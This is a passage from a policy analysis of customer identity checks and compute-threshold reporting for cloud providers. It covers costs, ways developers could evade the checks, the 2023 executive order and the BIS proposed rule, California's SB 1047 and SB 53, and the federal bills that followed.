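| Running the programme | About 330 hours a year | 500 to 3,000 full-time staff at 97 percent of the banks surveyed |

The cost per check matters a great deal when there are many accounts. If 2,000 firms each checked 1,000 customers, they would spend $78 million a year at $39 per check, $1 billion at the banks' lowest figure of $500, and $9 billion at $4,500. The true cost is probably well below that, because a bank review that takes months presumably concerns a complicated corporate client, and someone renting space for a website is much easier to check. But 20 minutes looks too short for checking a foreign company whose owners the provider has to trace. Providers rarely ask about beneficial owners now, and for most companies that information is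 not public.

The rule would have cost small providers much more per customer than large ones, because a company has to rebuild its sign-up process whether it has a thousand customers or a million. BIS considered exempting small firms but refused because hackers could use them instead. It noted that about 99 percent of roughly 1,800 American telecommunications resellers had fewer than 500 employees, but it had no data on how many of them sold cloud services. It also lacked the data to put a dollar value on the rule's benefits, so it could not show that they exceeded even its own estimate of the cost.

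By the same figures, checks on frontier developers look cheap. A provider that reviewed a dozen such customers at $4,500 each would spend $54,000, while a single training run at GPT-4's scale costs about $70 million. Checking the corporate documents that Egan and Heim list would be closer to a bank's review than to a passport check, but very few customers would have to go through it.

### Customers who might leave

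American companies would have faced these costs alone. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) noted that no US ally had announced a similar requirement. BSA worried most about delay, because a customer that has to wait for an American provider to verify its identity may sign up with a foreign one that lets it in immediately. BSA therefore wanted providers to be able to open accounts before finishing the check. That would make the check much less useful against hackers, who may need a server for only an afternoon, but would do little harm with a large training run, which lasts for weeks and which the provider can stop at any time.

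The technology trade association CCIA (2024) predicted in its comment that providers would also withdraw free services. Some of these services protect small businesses and charities, at little or no charge, against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it fails. A free account brings in no money to pay for an identity check, so a rule meant to improve security could leave some websites without this protection.

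Foreign privacy law was another concern. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, which is hard to reconcile with the proposed rule's two-year retention period. BSA suggested a maximum of 90 days. Eleven trade associations, including Japanese and German business groups, warned in the joint letter published by CCIA that the rule could endanger the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Companies rely on the framework to move personal data across the Atlantic, and it depends on a European Commission decision that American data protection is adequate. CCIA also saw a conflict with the Justice Department's work on rules to keep large collections of Americans' personal data away from hostile countries, because the identity checks would create more such collections.

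CCIA and BSA argued that customers would have an incentive to leave, but gave no figures for how many would. The argument is plausible for a web host's customers, who have plenty of alternatives. A developer who needed 25,000 of the best chips in one cluster had far fewer alternatives in 2024, although orders such as Yotta's in India suggested this would change.

### What bank KYC can and cannot show

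Egan and Heim cite an estimate by the data company LexisNexis that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022, out of $274.1 billion worldwide. The 2024 federal budget gave the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network $229 million, so the institutions' spending was about 180 times the budget of the agency that supervises them. Critics of cloud KYC can fairly use these figures as a warning about how large such a system can become, since a government has little reason to limit checks it does not pay for.

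However, the $40.7 billion covers all work against financial crime, including transaction monitoring and sanctions checks, and KYC is only part of it. Interconnected, a technology blog, pointed out in 2023 that the United States had more than 4,000 banks but only a handful of cloud companies that mattered for AI. It argued that these companies would find KYC manageable because they already host systems for banks and know the banks' compliance requirements. This argument is only partly convincing, because a cloud company can run a bank's software for years without having to establish who owns the companies that bank there.

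The history of enforcement supports both sides. After years of poor compliance, reporting jumped when the Bank of Boston was fined in 1985. Egan and Heim take this as evidence that penalties work, though they also want the regulator to coach companies on how to comply. But the number of reports is a poor measure of success, because it shows that banks responded to the fine but not how much money laundering they prevented. Customers also became better at evasion, so some of the extra reports may have concerned people with nothing to hide.

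Heavy penalties can also make a rule more expensive. The 2024 proposal allowed fines of up to $1 million and prison sentences of up to 20 years. BSA called these penalties disproportionate, and the Coalition expected worried providers to demand documents from every customer. A regulator with only a few providers to supervise could perhaps rely more on inspections and less on the threat of prison.

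### Stolen identities

A hacker can pass an identity check with someone else's identity. The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, whose members are industry executives, told the White House in 2023 that checking foreign cloud customers would be "unlikely to decrease" abuse. The committee expected the market in stolen identities to grow to meet the new demand, a prediction that the Internet Infrastructure Coalition and CCIA both cited. CCIA added that some attackers do not need an account. The Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon worked through routers and security cameras it had broken into.

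Evasion is probably the strongest argument against the rule as a defence against hackers. It matters less for frontier training, because a stolen credit card will not pay for 25,000 chips, and a provider negotiating a contract of that size can investigate the buyer. A well-funded developer would be more likely to hide behind a shell company or stay below the threshold.

### Splitting a training run among four providers

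The GPT-4-scale run in the earlier example takes about 14 million hours on H100 chips. If the developer splits it equally among four providers, each bills for about 3.5 million hours, or a quarter of the threshold. Egan and Heim's first warning comes at 50 percent, so this would not trigger it. A provider that counted every chip at its full rated speed would calculate 63 percent, which would trigger the first warning but not the duty to complete the check. With six providers, the same method would give 42 percent, too low for any warning.

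If the developer used the four providers one after another, the speed records that Heim and colleagues proposed would expose it, since each provider would see 25,000 chips working at once. Using all four at the same time would be harder to spot because each provider would see only 6,250 chips. Those chips would take about 93 days to reach the threshold, just outside the 90-day period that Heim and colleagues used. However, the four groups of chips would have to exchange updates over long distances, which is why developers much prefer a single cluster. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research on low-bandwidth training that suggests this obstacle is shrinking.

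To see the whole run, somebody has to add up the four bills, which would need several rules that the 2023 proposals only sketched:

- Providers would have to verify customers well below the threshold, perhaps at a tenth of it, because otherwise nobody has reliable names to compare.
- They would have to record the same identifiers, including beneficial owners, so that four subsidiaries of one company do not look like four customers.
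- They would have to report chip-hours for the same period, with the same assumptions about speed, to one body that adds them up.
- The law would have to allow them to share the information.

Heim and Egan's suggested private set intersection would match customers across providers but would not add up their hours. Egan and Heim were partly reassured by a statement from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that well-designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and they wanted similar guidance for compute. The comparison is imperfect, because a list of who is buying how many chips from whom is much more useful to a competitor than a warning about a virus.

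The Stored Communications Act restricts disclosure to the government more than disclosure between companies. As BSA notes, it lets providers disclose customer records, though not the content of communications, to anyone other than a government body. An industry clearing house could therefore probably receive the chip-hours. It is less clear whether the clearing house could then give the names to the Commerce Department without a subpoena or a new law. The clearing house would also miss any compute the developer bought abroad. If two of the four providers were foreign companies outside the scheme, the pooled total would be only half the threshold.

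Checking customers at a tenth of the threshold would bring back only a little of the cost. At $5 per chip-hour, a tenth of this run costs about $7 million, and customers who spend that much normally deal with a sales team already. The extra customers would be AI companies, universities and large businesses, while ordinary users would still be far below the lower threshold.

### Thresholds that go out of date

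Interconnected supported cloud KYC but thought a compute threshold would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to set, because the cost of training keeps falling. It also argued that for threats from abroad, the customer's identity matters more than the amount of compute, since an American regulator would want to know if a terrorist group ran even a tiny workload on AI chips. Interconnected preferred constant checks of customer lists against government blacklists, with an automatic report on any unknown customer who suddenly started using AI chips.

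In her 2024 paper *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker made the broader argument that the thresholds governments had adopted were shortsighted, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

A fixed threshold becomes less useful as algorithms improve and chips get cheaper. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of capability every year. After three years, a developer could match a model that once took 10^26 operations with 1.25 × 10^25, an eighth of the threshold and less than outside estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4. The scheme would then miss some of the capabilities it was meant to catch. Meanwhile, as chips get cheaper, more companies would cross the threshold with models that were no longer at the frontier, and providers would have to check more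 and more customers.

The regular reviews that Egan and Heim wanted would help, but a changing threshold is harder to plan for. BSA complained that providers would have no predictable benchmark because BIS could keep revising its technical conditions. A lower threshold is also of limited use against a model that has already been trained.

Later proposals have mostly kept thresholds and added other ways of deciding whom to check. In 2025, Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed that an expert panel revise the threshold. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 combines an amount of computing power with the location of the customer's headquarters or parent company. That partly answers Interconnected's point about identity, though a small workload can still fall below the threshold.

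### Replies and a narrower scheme

Egan and Heim's main reply to the objection from cost is that the scheme would affect few companies. They named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle as examples, all with enough staff and money to comply. Small firms would mostly avoid the full check because they have too few chips to exceed the threshold. Interconnected, however, warned that rules for large clouds tend to entrench them, and called it unsurprising that Microsoft and OpenAI had promoted the idea. A high threshold reduces that problem for ordinary web hosts, but a small company that specialises in renting out AI chips could still need a compliance department before serving its first frontier customer.

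For small firms that do fall under the rules, the industry's own suggestions might help more. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked for safe harbours, which would protect a provider from penalties if it followed a defined set of steps. BSA wanted providers with recognised cybersecurity certificates to be automatically exempt from the general identity checks. BIS had offered an exemption for companies with good programmes against abuse, but CCIA complained that BIS had no deadline for a decision, that companies could not appeal, and that BIS could withdraw the exemption at any time. A small company would therefore take a risk by spending its money on such a programme instead of on the checks.

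BSA and the joint letter both asked BIS to separate the AI duty from the rule against hackers. BSA said KYC could play "an important role" in AI oversight if it focused on the most capable models. It supported a threshold of 10^26 operations, which Heim and Egan had endorsed four months earlier. BSA acknowledged that the threshold would sometimes catch harmless customers and miss powerful smaller models, but preferred it to asking providers to judge what a model could do.

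Under BSA's version, foreign customers would report their own use of compute to the US government, and the provider would only check that they had done so. This would cost providers much less, and they would not have to send protected records to the government. The duty could also apply to a developer's total use, so a company that split a training run among four providers and did not report it would be breaking the law even if none of them noticed. But a foreign company willing to hide a training run may not fear an American penalty, and a provider that sees only a quarter of the run would not know to ask for a report.

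## Whether to check foreign customers or all: the US executive order and proposed rule of 2023 and 2024

If customer checks are meant to show a government who is training frontier models, providers should check every very large customer, American or foreign. Most of the leading developers are American, and a model that can help someone build a weapon is just as dangerous if an American company trained it. Egan and Heim's scheme therefore treated all customers alike. But the emergency powers that President Biden used in October 2023 to involve compute providers in AI policy apply only to foreign customers. BIS's proposed rule to carry out his order combined reports on AI training with the identity checks that Commerce had been planning against hackers since 2021. The rule would have required providers to check foreign customers of every size, while exempting American companies with American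 owners however much computing power they rented.

### Two legal powers in one order

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, used separate laws for developers and for compute providers. For developers it relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The order gave Commerce 90 days to require companies working on powerful general-purpose models to report their training plans (Federal Register, 2023). They also had to report who owned the finished weights, how they protected them, and how the model did in "red-team" tests, in which testers try to get it to do something harmful. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

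The order covered American developers, but it relied on them to report their own activities. A cloud company had to tell the government that it owned a large cluster, but not who was renting it. If an American developer didn't report a training run, officials had no second source to check.

The legal basis for the providers' duties was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency over a threat from abroad. Biden used the emergency declared over cyberattacks in 2015, which is also the basis for the 2021 order on foreign cloud customers, and did not declare a new one over AI. In his message to Congress, printed by the U.S. House of Representatives as *House Document 118-75*, he described the new duties as a response to that emergency and to "developments in associated technologies".

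This choice of emergency limited which models the providers would report as well as which customers. Because the emergency was hacking, their reports had to be about hacking, at least on paper. Commerce was to propose that they report foreign customers who trained large models that could potentially help with cyberattacks. The developers' own reports, by contrast, had to cover tests related to biological weapons.

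A provider would also have to cut off any foreign reseller that did not report such training runs, and would pass the reports it received to Commerce. It would have to make sure that its foreign resellers verified the identity of their own foreign customers.

### What the threshold of 10^26 operations covered

The order set temporary thresholds, to apply until Commerce chose its own.

| What the report is about | Who reports | Temporary threshold |
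|---|---|---|
| A model | The developer | More than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data is mainly biological sequences |
| A computing cluster | The owner | A peak speed of 10^20 operations per second in one data centre, with fast links between the machines |
| A foreign customer's training run | The provider, once a rule is in force | More than 10^26 operations, on a cluster that meets the same description |

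To meet the second condition in the last row, a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second, a cluster would need 100,000 H100 chips at 10^15 operations per second each. In the example that Heim and Egan gave BIS that December, 48,000 H100s running for 60 days would have reached 10^26 operations with less than half that peak speed. Even at the chips' faster 8-bit rating, the cluster would have fallen slightly short. Depending on which rated speed Commerce counted, a foreign customer could have trained a model above the 10^26 threshold without the provider having to report it. A customer who divided the work between two data centres might also have avoided being reported.

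The threshold for the provider's report was also no lower for biological models. A training run of 10^23 operations costs about $350,000 at $5 per chip-hour, a thousandth of the cost of a run at 10^26. An American company that trained a biological model of that size had to report it, but if a foreign company rented chips from an American provider for the same project, the provider would have had nothing to report.

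### Whom the proposed rule would have checked

The Bureau of Industry and Security published its proposal on 29 January 2024, a day after the 90-day deadline. The proposal covered any US person offering IaaS, including American resellers. A foreign subsidiary of an American cloud company did not count as a provider, but one that resold its parent's computing power might have counted as a foreign reseller.

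To separate foreign customers from American ones, BIS counted anyone located in the United States as a US person, as the export rules do. That included a Chinese engineer renting servers from an apartment in California. But an American company was exempt only if all its beneficial owners were US persons. BIS defined beneficial owners as FinCEN does, so a provider would have had to check a start-up in Boston if an investor in Toronto owned 30 percent of it.

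The ownership test would have closed the most obvious way around a foreign-only rule, setting up an American company and renting through it. Providers would also have had to find out who owned their American corporate customers before they could exempt them. Under BIS's explanation of the rule, providers would have collected basic details from every prospective customer, but the draft text required the full list only from foreign ones.

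Each provider would have written its own customer identification program, suited to its size and risks. The program had to give the provider a "reasonable belief" that it knew who each foreign customer was, and say what the provider would do if it could not verify someone. The list of required information came mostly from the 2021 order. BIS added beneficial owners, which that order had not mentioned, and dropped national identification numbers because public commenters had persuaded it that checking them would be too burdensome.

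Providers would have had to certify their programs to BIS every year. The certification would have included the number of customers, a list of foreign resellers and details of every foreign account the provider had failed to verify. BIS could have asked for an audit or carried out its own assessment.

### Reports on foreign training runs

A provider would have had 15 days to file a report once it had "knowledge" that a foreign person's transaction could result in a large model of the kind described in the order. The report would have included the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and the customer's measures for protecting the weights. It would also have listed any security breach in the previous four years that had exposed the weights or source code. BIS estimated that each report would take 20 minutes on average to fill in.

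BIS gave examples of what companies would have to report. One was an American cloud company investing in a foreign developer and paying partly in computing credits, if it has reason to believe the developer will use them for such a model. Another was a project that meets the technical conditions only after training has begun. If an American company trained a model for a foreign client on machines in someone else's building, the company doing the training would report, not the building's owner.

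The proposal did not require providers to search for training runs, but it defined "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, which BIS could infer if a provider had deliberately avoided the facts. Providers would also have had to state in their annual certificate what tools they used to detect large training runs. BIS would probably have contacted any provider that answered "none", so the rule would have pushed large providers towards the kind of workload monitoring that Heim and colleagues were then describing.

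The "special measures" carried over from the 2021 order gave BIS no clear power to stop a training run, because they still required a finding about cyberattacks. Before using one, the Commerce Secretary would have had to consult other departments, weigh the harm to legitimate business and publish the reasons. Each measure would have expired after a year unless renewed. The proposal's explanation said a measure would bind 30 days after publication, but its draft text gave providers 180 days. Either delay would have made the measures more useful against persistent groups and lax resellers than against any particular attack.

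The maximum civil fine was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a training run that cost $350 million, the fine could have reached $700 million.

### The same check for a website and a training cluster

The identity checks had no compute threshold. If BIS used one, it expected to do so in the later technical conditions for AI reports. The proposed rule therefore differed from Egan and Heim's two levels of scrutiny in how it treated both small and large customers.

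| Customer | What the provider does under Egan and Heim's scheme | What the provider does under the proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign, small account | Light check | Verify the customer and its beneficial owners |
| American, small account | Light check | Establish that the customer and its owners are US persons |
| Foreign, frontier training | Full check, monitoring, and a report if the customer matches a high-risk profile | The same check as for a small account, plus a report on the training run |
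| American, frontier training | Full check, monitoring, and a report if the customer matches a high-risk profile | Establish that the customer and its owners are US persons |

BIS told providers to base their procedures on risk, so a sensible provider would have checked a foreign company asking for 25,000 chips more closely than one asking for a web server. But the rule did not define that difference, and it gave small customers no relief. No known model had passed 10^26 operations in early 2024, so if BIS had kept that threshold, providers would at first have verified every foreign account holder while sending the government few AI reports or none.

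The exemption would have come closer to what the researchers wanted, apparently by accident. A provider could have asked to replace the identity checks with a programme for detecting and deterring abuse. It would have had to list warning signs, respond to them, train its staff and get approval from senior management. BIS would also have considered whether the provider cooperated with investigators and shared data with other providers. An exempt provider would not have had to check the identities of its ordinary foreign customers, but it would still have had to report foreign training runs, naming the few customers who trained very large models and those customers' owners. This would have been roughly a check above a threshold, except that it left out Americans and the rule did not say how providers should verify the names they reported.

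### What AI policy researchers told BIS

BIS had received 522 comments when the comment period closed, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. Few came from people who study AI policy, and those few disagreed on what to change. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, wrote its *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* (2024) to help BIS shape the rule. Heim and Egan had advised BIS six weeks before the proposal, in their comment on an export control rule.

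The most detailed response from AI policy researchers came from Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), two analysts at CSET. They recommended starting the identity checks but delaying the AI reports until allied governments agreed to adopt similar reporting. They argued that foreign developers would not want the US government to have details of their models and could avoid this by renting from a provider in another country, and that allies might resent the reports on their companies' behalf. They suggested that BIS could meanwhile build an online portal for the identity certificates and later adapt it for AI reports.

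This was nearly the reverse of Egan and Heim's priorities, since it kept the part that covered every foreign account and postponed the part about frontier models. It makes sense if the main worry is hackers, but it would have left the government with many customers' names and no information about the training of frontier models, perhaps for years, because the United States had not begun to persuade its allies on this point. The AI reports were also the least likely to drive customers away, because frontier developers had the fewest alternatives.

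Feldgoise and Dohmen were more convincing when they questioned the purpose of the reports. BIS had explained how hackers use rented servers, but not why it needed to know about the *training* of large models. Much of the harm from a model depends on how people use it, which nobody knows until someone deploys it. A hacker can also use an existing free model, as criminals had recently done with Meta's Llama 2. Feldgoise and Dohmen suggested that BIS consider looking for dangerous deployments instead, if that was technically possible, and say so if it had other threats in mind.

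BIS, or at least the White House, very likely had dangers besides cyberattacks in mind, since the same section of the order requires developers to report on biological weapons and on models that copy themselves. The emergency powers behind the rule made it awkward to give those reasons. BIS had to base the rule on cyberattacks, even though almost nobody planning one needs to train a model with 10^26 operations. A rule written for frontier safety would have started from the largest training runs and covered all their dangers.

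They also thought the definition of a reportable model was too loose, because most recent language models can write computer code and so could arguably assist a cyberattack. They wanted BIS to explain what "potentially capable" meant and to add a compute threshold, which they called imperfect but probably the best option. They said the definition was also hard to apply during development, since a developer might train a model several times, passing the threshold each time, and see dangerous abilities only in the last version. In an earlier comment on the chip rules, CSET had said that BIS would also need to decide whether to take any action after identifying such a model. The proposed rule let BIS ask for more information but did not say what would follow.

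The Institute for Security and Technology preferred the exemption for anti-abuse programmes to identity checks. It argued that companies would use the exemption only if BIS gave them time to set up a programme, specified the minimum it must contain, and offered a fair procedure before revoking an exemption.

Heim and colleagues wanted American customers checked too, but none of these three suggestions would have done that. Checking Americans would have required a different legal power, which BIS could not give itself. The strongest practical argument for including them is that officials could have compared a developer's own report with its provider's. The argument against is that American developers are already subject to American courts and subpoenas, and have stronger constitutional rights than foreign customers. Whether or not Americans were included, the separate rules that BSA asked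 for could have helped, because an AI rule could then have had its own threshold and perhaps, later, its own legal basis.

### What became of the order and the rule

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* lists it as defunct. The revocation removed the instructions behind the AI reports and reseller checks for foreign customers, as well as the instruction to collect reports from American developers.

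The 2021 order is probably still in force. Trump signed it, and the orders he revoked in January 2025 were Biden's. The 2021 order relies on the cyber emergency declared in 2015. Trump amended the order declaring that emergency in June 2025 but did not end the emergency (Federal Register, 2025). If the 2021 order is still in force, Commerce is still under presidential instruction to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers.

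The proposed rule has never taken effect, and its public record contains no final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security. An agency can leave a proposal pending for years without withdrawing it. The US government's twice-yearly regulatory agenda lists the rules that agencies say they are still working on, but the dates it gives are not binding.

BIS could in principle finalize the identity checks alone, which is close to what Feldgoise and Dohmen had recommended. It would have trouble finalizing the AI reporting requirement, because the 2021 order covers identities, records and restrictions on accounts, and only a generous reading would find in it a duty to report training runs. A future official might still argue that the requirement could survive the revocation of Order 14110, since the proposal's formal list of legal authorities omits that order and names the 2021 order and an earlier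 one on technology supply chains. Restoring the duty to report would almost certainly require a new order or an act of Congress.

### Whether research shaped the order

Egan and Heim's paper appeared ten days before Biden signed the executive order. Both documents called for compute providers to report certain customers to the government, used a compute threshold, and addressed resellers. These similarities do not show that the White House adopted the paper's proposal.

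Ten days is very little time to add a section to a long order that many departments have to review, and the White House had said in July that it was drafting one. Whoever drafted the passage on foreign resellers evidently worked from the 2021 order. Its list of the records that resellers must keep follows the 2021 list almost item by item, including cryptocurrency wallets but omitting the national identification number. Egan and Heim also cited the 2021 order as legal authority for their scheme, so some of the resemblance between their scheme and the 2023 order comes from this common source.

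The 2021 order has no training reports, compute threshold or description of a cluster, so the AI provisions in Biden's order must have come from somewhere else. People who worked on compute governance are the obvious candidates, but these include more than Egan and Heim. Microsoft had publicly suggested in May that cloud operators report large training runs, and Whittlestone, Heim and colleagues had advised the British government to monitor compute. The October paper proposed an initial threshold near the level of GPT-4. Biden's threshold was about five times higher, and Heim and Egan endorsed it only afterwards.

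There is less evidence of Egan and Heim's influence in the proposed rule than in the order. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule, it said it had incorporated many of the public comments on the 2021 notice, an explanation repeated in the trade newsletter WTTL. Those comments were written before the compute proposals existed. In the rule's discussion section, BIS responded to them at length and recorded dropping national identification numbers from the text because of them, but cited no research on compute governance. Where BIS had some freedom, as in deciding whether small accounts should face lighter checks, it mostly chose the opposite of what Egan and Heim had proposed.

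Papers could still have influenced policy in less visible ways. Researchers often show drafts to officials or brief them in person, so a paper's ideas may spread before it is published. Officials also move between think tanks and government, and they may use an idea without remembering where they read it.

Dated drafts of section 4.2 would be the best evidence. If drafts from the summer of 2023 already included the training reports, the published paper cannot have been their source, although conversations with its authors could have been. Calendars and emails would show whom the drafters met. The Commerce Department's records are open to freedom-of-information requests now, but White House records generally stay closed to them until five years after a president leaves office, which for Biden is January 2030. A first-hand account from someone who worked on the section could settle the matter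 sooner, particularly if it explained where the figure of 10^26 came from. On the present evidence, the identity checks came from the 2021 order, and the AI reports probably owe something to compute researchers as a group, but there is little reason to credit the October paper in particular.

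## Whether legislatures should impose the duty: bills in Congress and California

The work on reports of foreign training runs rested on an executive order, so President Trump was able to end it with a signature. Some supporters of customer checks, including Egan and Heim, had thought the government could start with its existing powers. BIS likewise issued its remote-access rule of November 2026 without waiting for Congress. Other supporters wanted a statute, which a president cannot revoke. An act of Congress could also cover American customers, which the emergency powers behind both orders cannot do, and could let providers report customers despite the Stored Communications Act. But legislators are slow to update outdated thresholds.

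Two bills came closest to becoming law. California's legislature passed one in 2024 that treated American and foreign customers alike, but the governor vetoed it. The US House of Representatives passed the other in January 2026, and it concerns only foreign access to American technology.

### Which clusters and customers SB 1047 covered

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, mainly covered developers, who would have had to write a safety protocol and test whether their models could cause mass casualties or similar disasters. One section covered operators of computing clusters. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines a cluster in the same terms as President Biden's executive order, a threshold of roughly 100,000 H100 chips, or half as many if their faster 8-bit rating counts.

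The operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model". Until 2027 this meant a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. At $5 an hour for an H100 chip, 10^26 operations would have cost about $350 million, so the cost condition would have made no difference at first. Once the price fell below about $1.44 an hour, a customer would have needed more than 10^26 operations to spend $100 million, and the effective threshold would have risen as computing got cheaper.

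The $100 million threshold would have kept the bill from covering customers behind the frontier as chips got cheaper, but it would also have exempted more models that are dangerous and cheap to train. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the threshold for computing operations by regulation, but not the dollar threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis of the bill as it stood in June, acknowledged that the legislature itself might have to revisit the dollar figure.

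Fine-tuning (further training) a covered model also produced a covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. An operator usually cannot see whether a customer is fine-tuning a model or training a new one, so a cautious operator might have checked every customer above that operations threshold. The threshold is not far above outside estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4.

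The section covered both American and foreign customers, and did not say that the cluster had to be in California. It did not apply to a company training on its own machines, because it would have no customer, but the bill's duties for developers would have covered that company.

### What the operator had to do

An operator would have needed written procedures to:

- obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, payment details, email address and telephone number;
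- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- validate this information and repeat the assessment before each further use, if the customer came back for that much computing power again;
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer used or administered the cluster, with the date and time of each access;
- keep records of all this for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request;
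- be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or operate models.

Most of the identity list, including the item on cryptocurrency wallets, comes from the 2021 order on foreign hackers. Like that order, the list leaves out beneficial owners, so a shell company could have answered truthfully without revealing who owned or controlled it. The explicit duty to validate the answers applied only to repeat customers. A developer who trained one very large model and never came back might therefore have faced a weaker check than a regular customer, although the bill implied that operators would use the contact details to verify identity.

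Under SB 1047, operators would not have reported to the state automatically, so the Attorney General would have had to know which operator to ask, and when. Even then, a request without a subpoena might not have been enough, because the Stored Communications Act restricts disclosure to state governments as well as the federal one. A state cannot write an exception to a federal law, and SB 1047 would not have applied where federal law overrode it.

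The shutdown provision required operators to be able to stop a customer but did not say when they had to do so. A court could presumably have ordered a shutdown, since the Attorney General could ask for an injunction. Heim and colleagues had wanted formal rules for such decisions and a way for customers to appeal, but the bill provided neither.

The fines for operators were small, at up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. A developer whose violation caused harm, or an imminent risk to public safety, could have paid 10 percent of the cost of the computing power, or $35 million on a $350 million training run. A $50,000 fine would hardly deter an operator earning $350 million from one customer, and it is far below the large fines Egan and Heim had wanted.

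### How the section changed

The March 2024 version also covered any model expected to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, a test no operator could have applied. By June, the definition used only thresholds for computing power and cost.

Other changes tightened some requirements and loosened others. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the March version would have required operators to validate customers' information every year and to be able to shut down their resources in an emergency. The final text dropped the reference to emergencies and extended the shutdown requirement to any model under the customer's control. The March penalties were a share of the cost of developing the model and seem to have applied to operators too, so the later fixed fines were a large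 concession. The final text also let operators ask a corporate customer for the company's contact details instead of an individual's.

Early versions of the bill would also have required operators to publish uniform prices. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's three sponsoring groups, wanted this because Amazon, Google and Microsoft control so much of the computing power that start-ups need. Legislators removed the pricing rule before the final vote but kept the customer checks.

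### Who supported and opposed the customer checks

The other sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the youth group Encode Justice, supported the bill because of the dangers of frontier models. Wiener gave the Senate committee a somewhat different reason for the customer checks, saying they would help prevent misuse by "malicious actors and geopolitical adversaries". His reason was partly about foreign threats, although the bill covered Americans too.

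The opponents included CCIA and SIIA, two of the trade associations that had objected to the federal rule that spring. But the industry complaints in the committee's analysis are mostly about developers. Opponents argued that the safety tests were vague, that the state would be adding to a patchwork of rules, and that developers would have to guard against imagined threats. The part of the analysis on cluster operators quotes no opponents. The bill already included the checks when the Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May.

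Anthropic (2024) made the clearest objection to the section. In a letter of 23 July, the company offered to support SB 1047 if the legislature made a long list of changes, including deleting the customer checks. It argued that the checks duplicated existing federal requirements and had nothing to do with developer safety.

The first argument was wrong when Anthropic made it, because the federal rule was only a proposal and would not have required reports on American customers' training runs. The second was more reasonable, since Anthropic wanted a narrower bill about what developers do. But the state could have used a provider's records to check what a developer said about its own training. Anthropic also had a stake in the bill, because it rented computing power on a large scale and would have been one of the customers.

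The legislature accepted some of Anthropic's other requests but kept the customer checks. In August, Anthropic listed the checks among the issues the amendments had not addressed, but thought the burden of the remaining provisions would probably be manageable if the state was judicious. That is a fairly mild complaint, and there is little sign that the section on cluster operators decided anyone's position on the bill.

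### The veto and the law that followed

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. His reasoning also applies to the customer checks, though he did not single them out, because the operators' duties depended on the same threshold. Egan and Heim had conceded the same weakness in 2023.

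A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law on frontier developers, also written by Wiener. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours for imminent threats, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The law also protects whistleblowers and keeps the plan for a public computing cluster. It omits the earlier bill's requirement that cluster operators check their customers, so California again relies on developers and their employees to say what they are training.

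Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, citing the lessons of SB 1047. SB 53 dropped the customer checks, but it also left out mandatory audits and the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, both of which had been much more controversial than the checks. There is therefore little reason to credit the removal of the customer checks for Anthropic's endorsement or the law's passage.

### The federal framework of 2024

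In April 2024, while SB 1047 was in committee, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a federal framework for extreme risks from AI. It covered models that could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware for AI development would report large purchases or uses to an oversight body and make sure that their customers, particularly foreign ones, were "known and vetted".

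This was close to what Egan and Heim had proposed. The framework covered Americans, gave foreign customers extra attention and suggested borrowing the threshold from Biden's order. It also included the automatic reports that SB 1047 lacked. But it was a short outline that left open which agency would be in charge and how providers would vet customers.

The senators followed it in December with a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have created a review office for frontier AI in the Commerce Department. The title emphasized American dominance, although the proposal had begun with extreme risks. They introduced the bill about two weeks before that Congress ended, too late for a realistic chance of a vote, and Romney then retired.

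### What the Remote Access Security Act would control

The Remote Access Security Act addresses the same problem as Representative Jackson's 2023 proposal, which would have ordered a ban. The newer Act would instead amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US law on exports with both civilian and military uses, so that BIS could control remote access as it controls shipments.

Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act on 7 April 2025. He brought it to the floor on 12 January 2026 under suspension of the rules, a procedure for widely supported bills that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The House passed it by 369 votes to 22.

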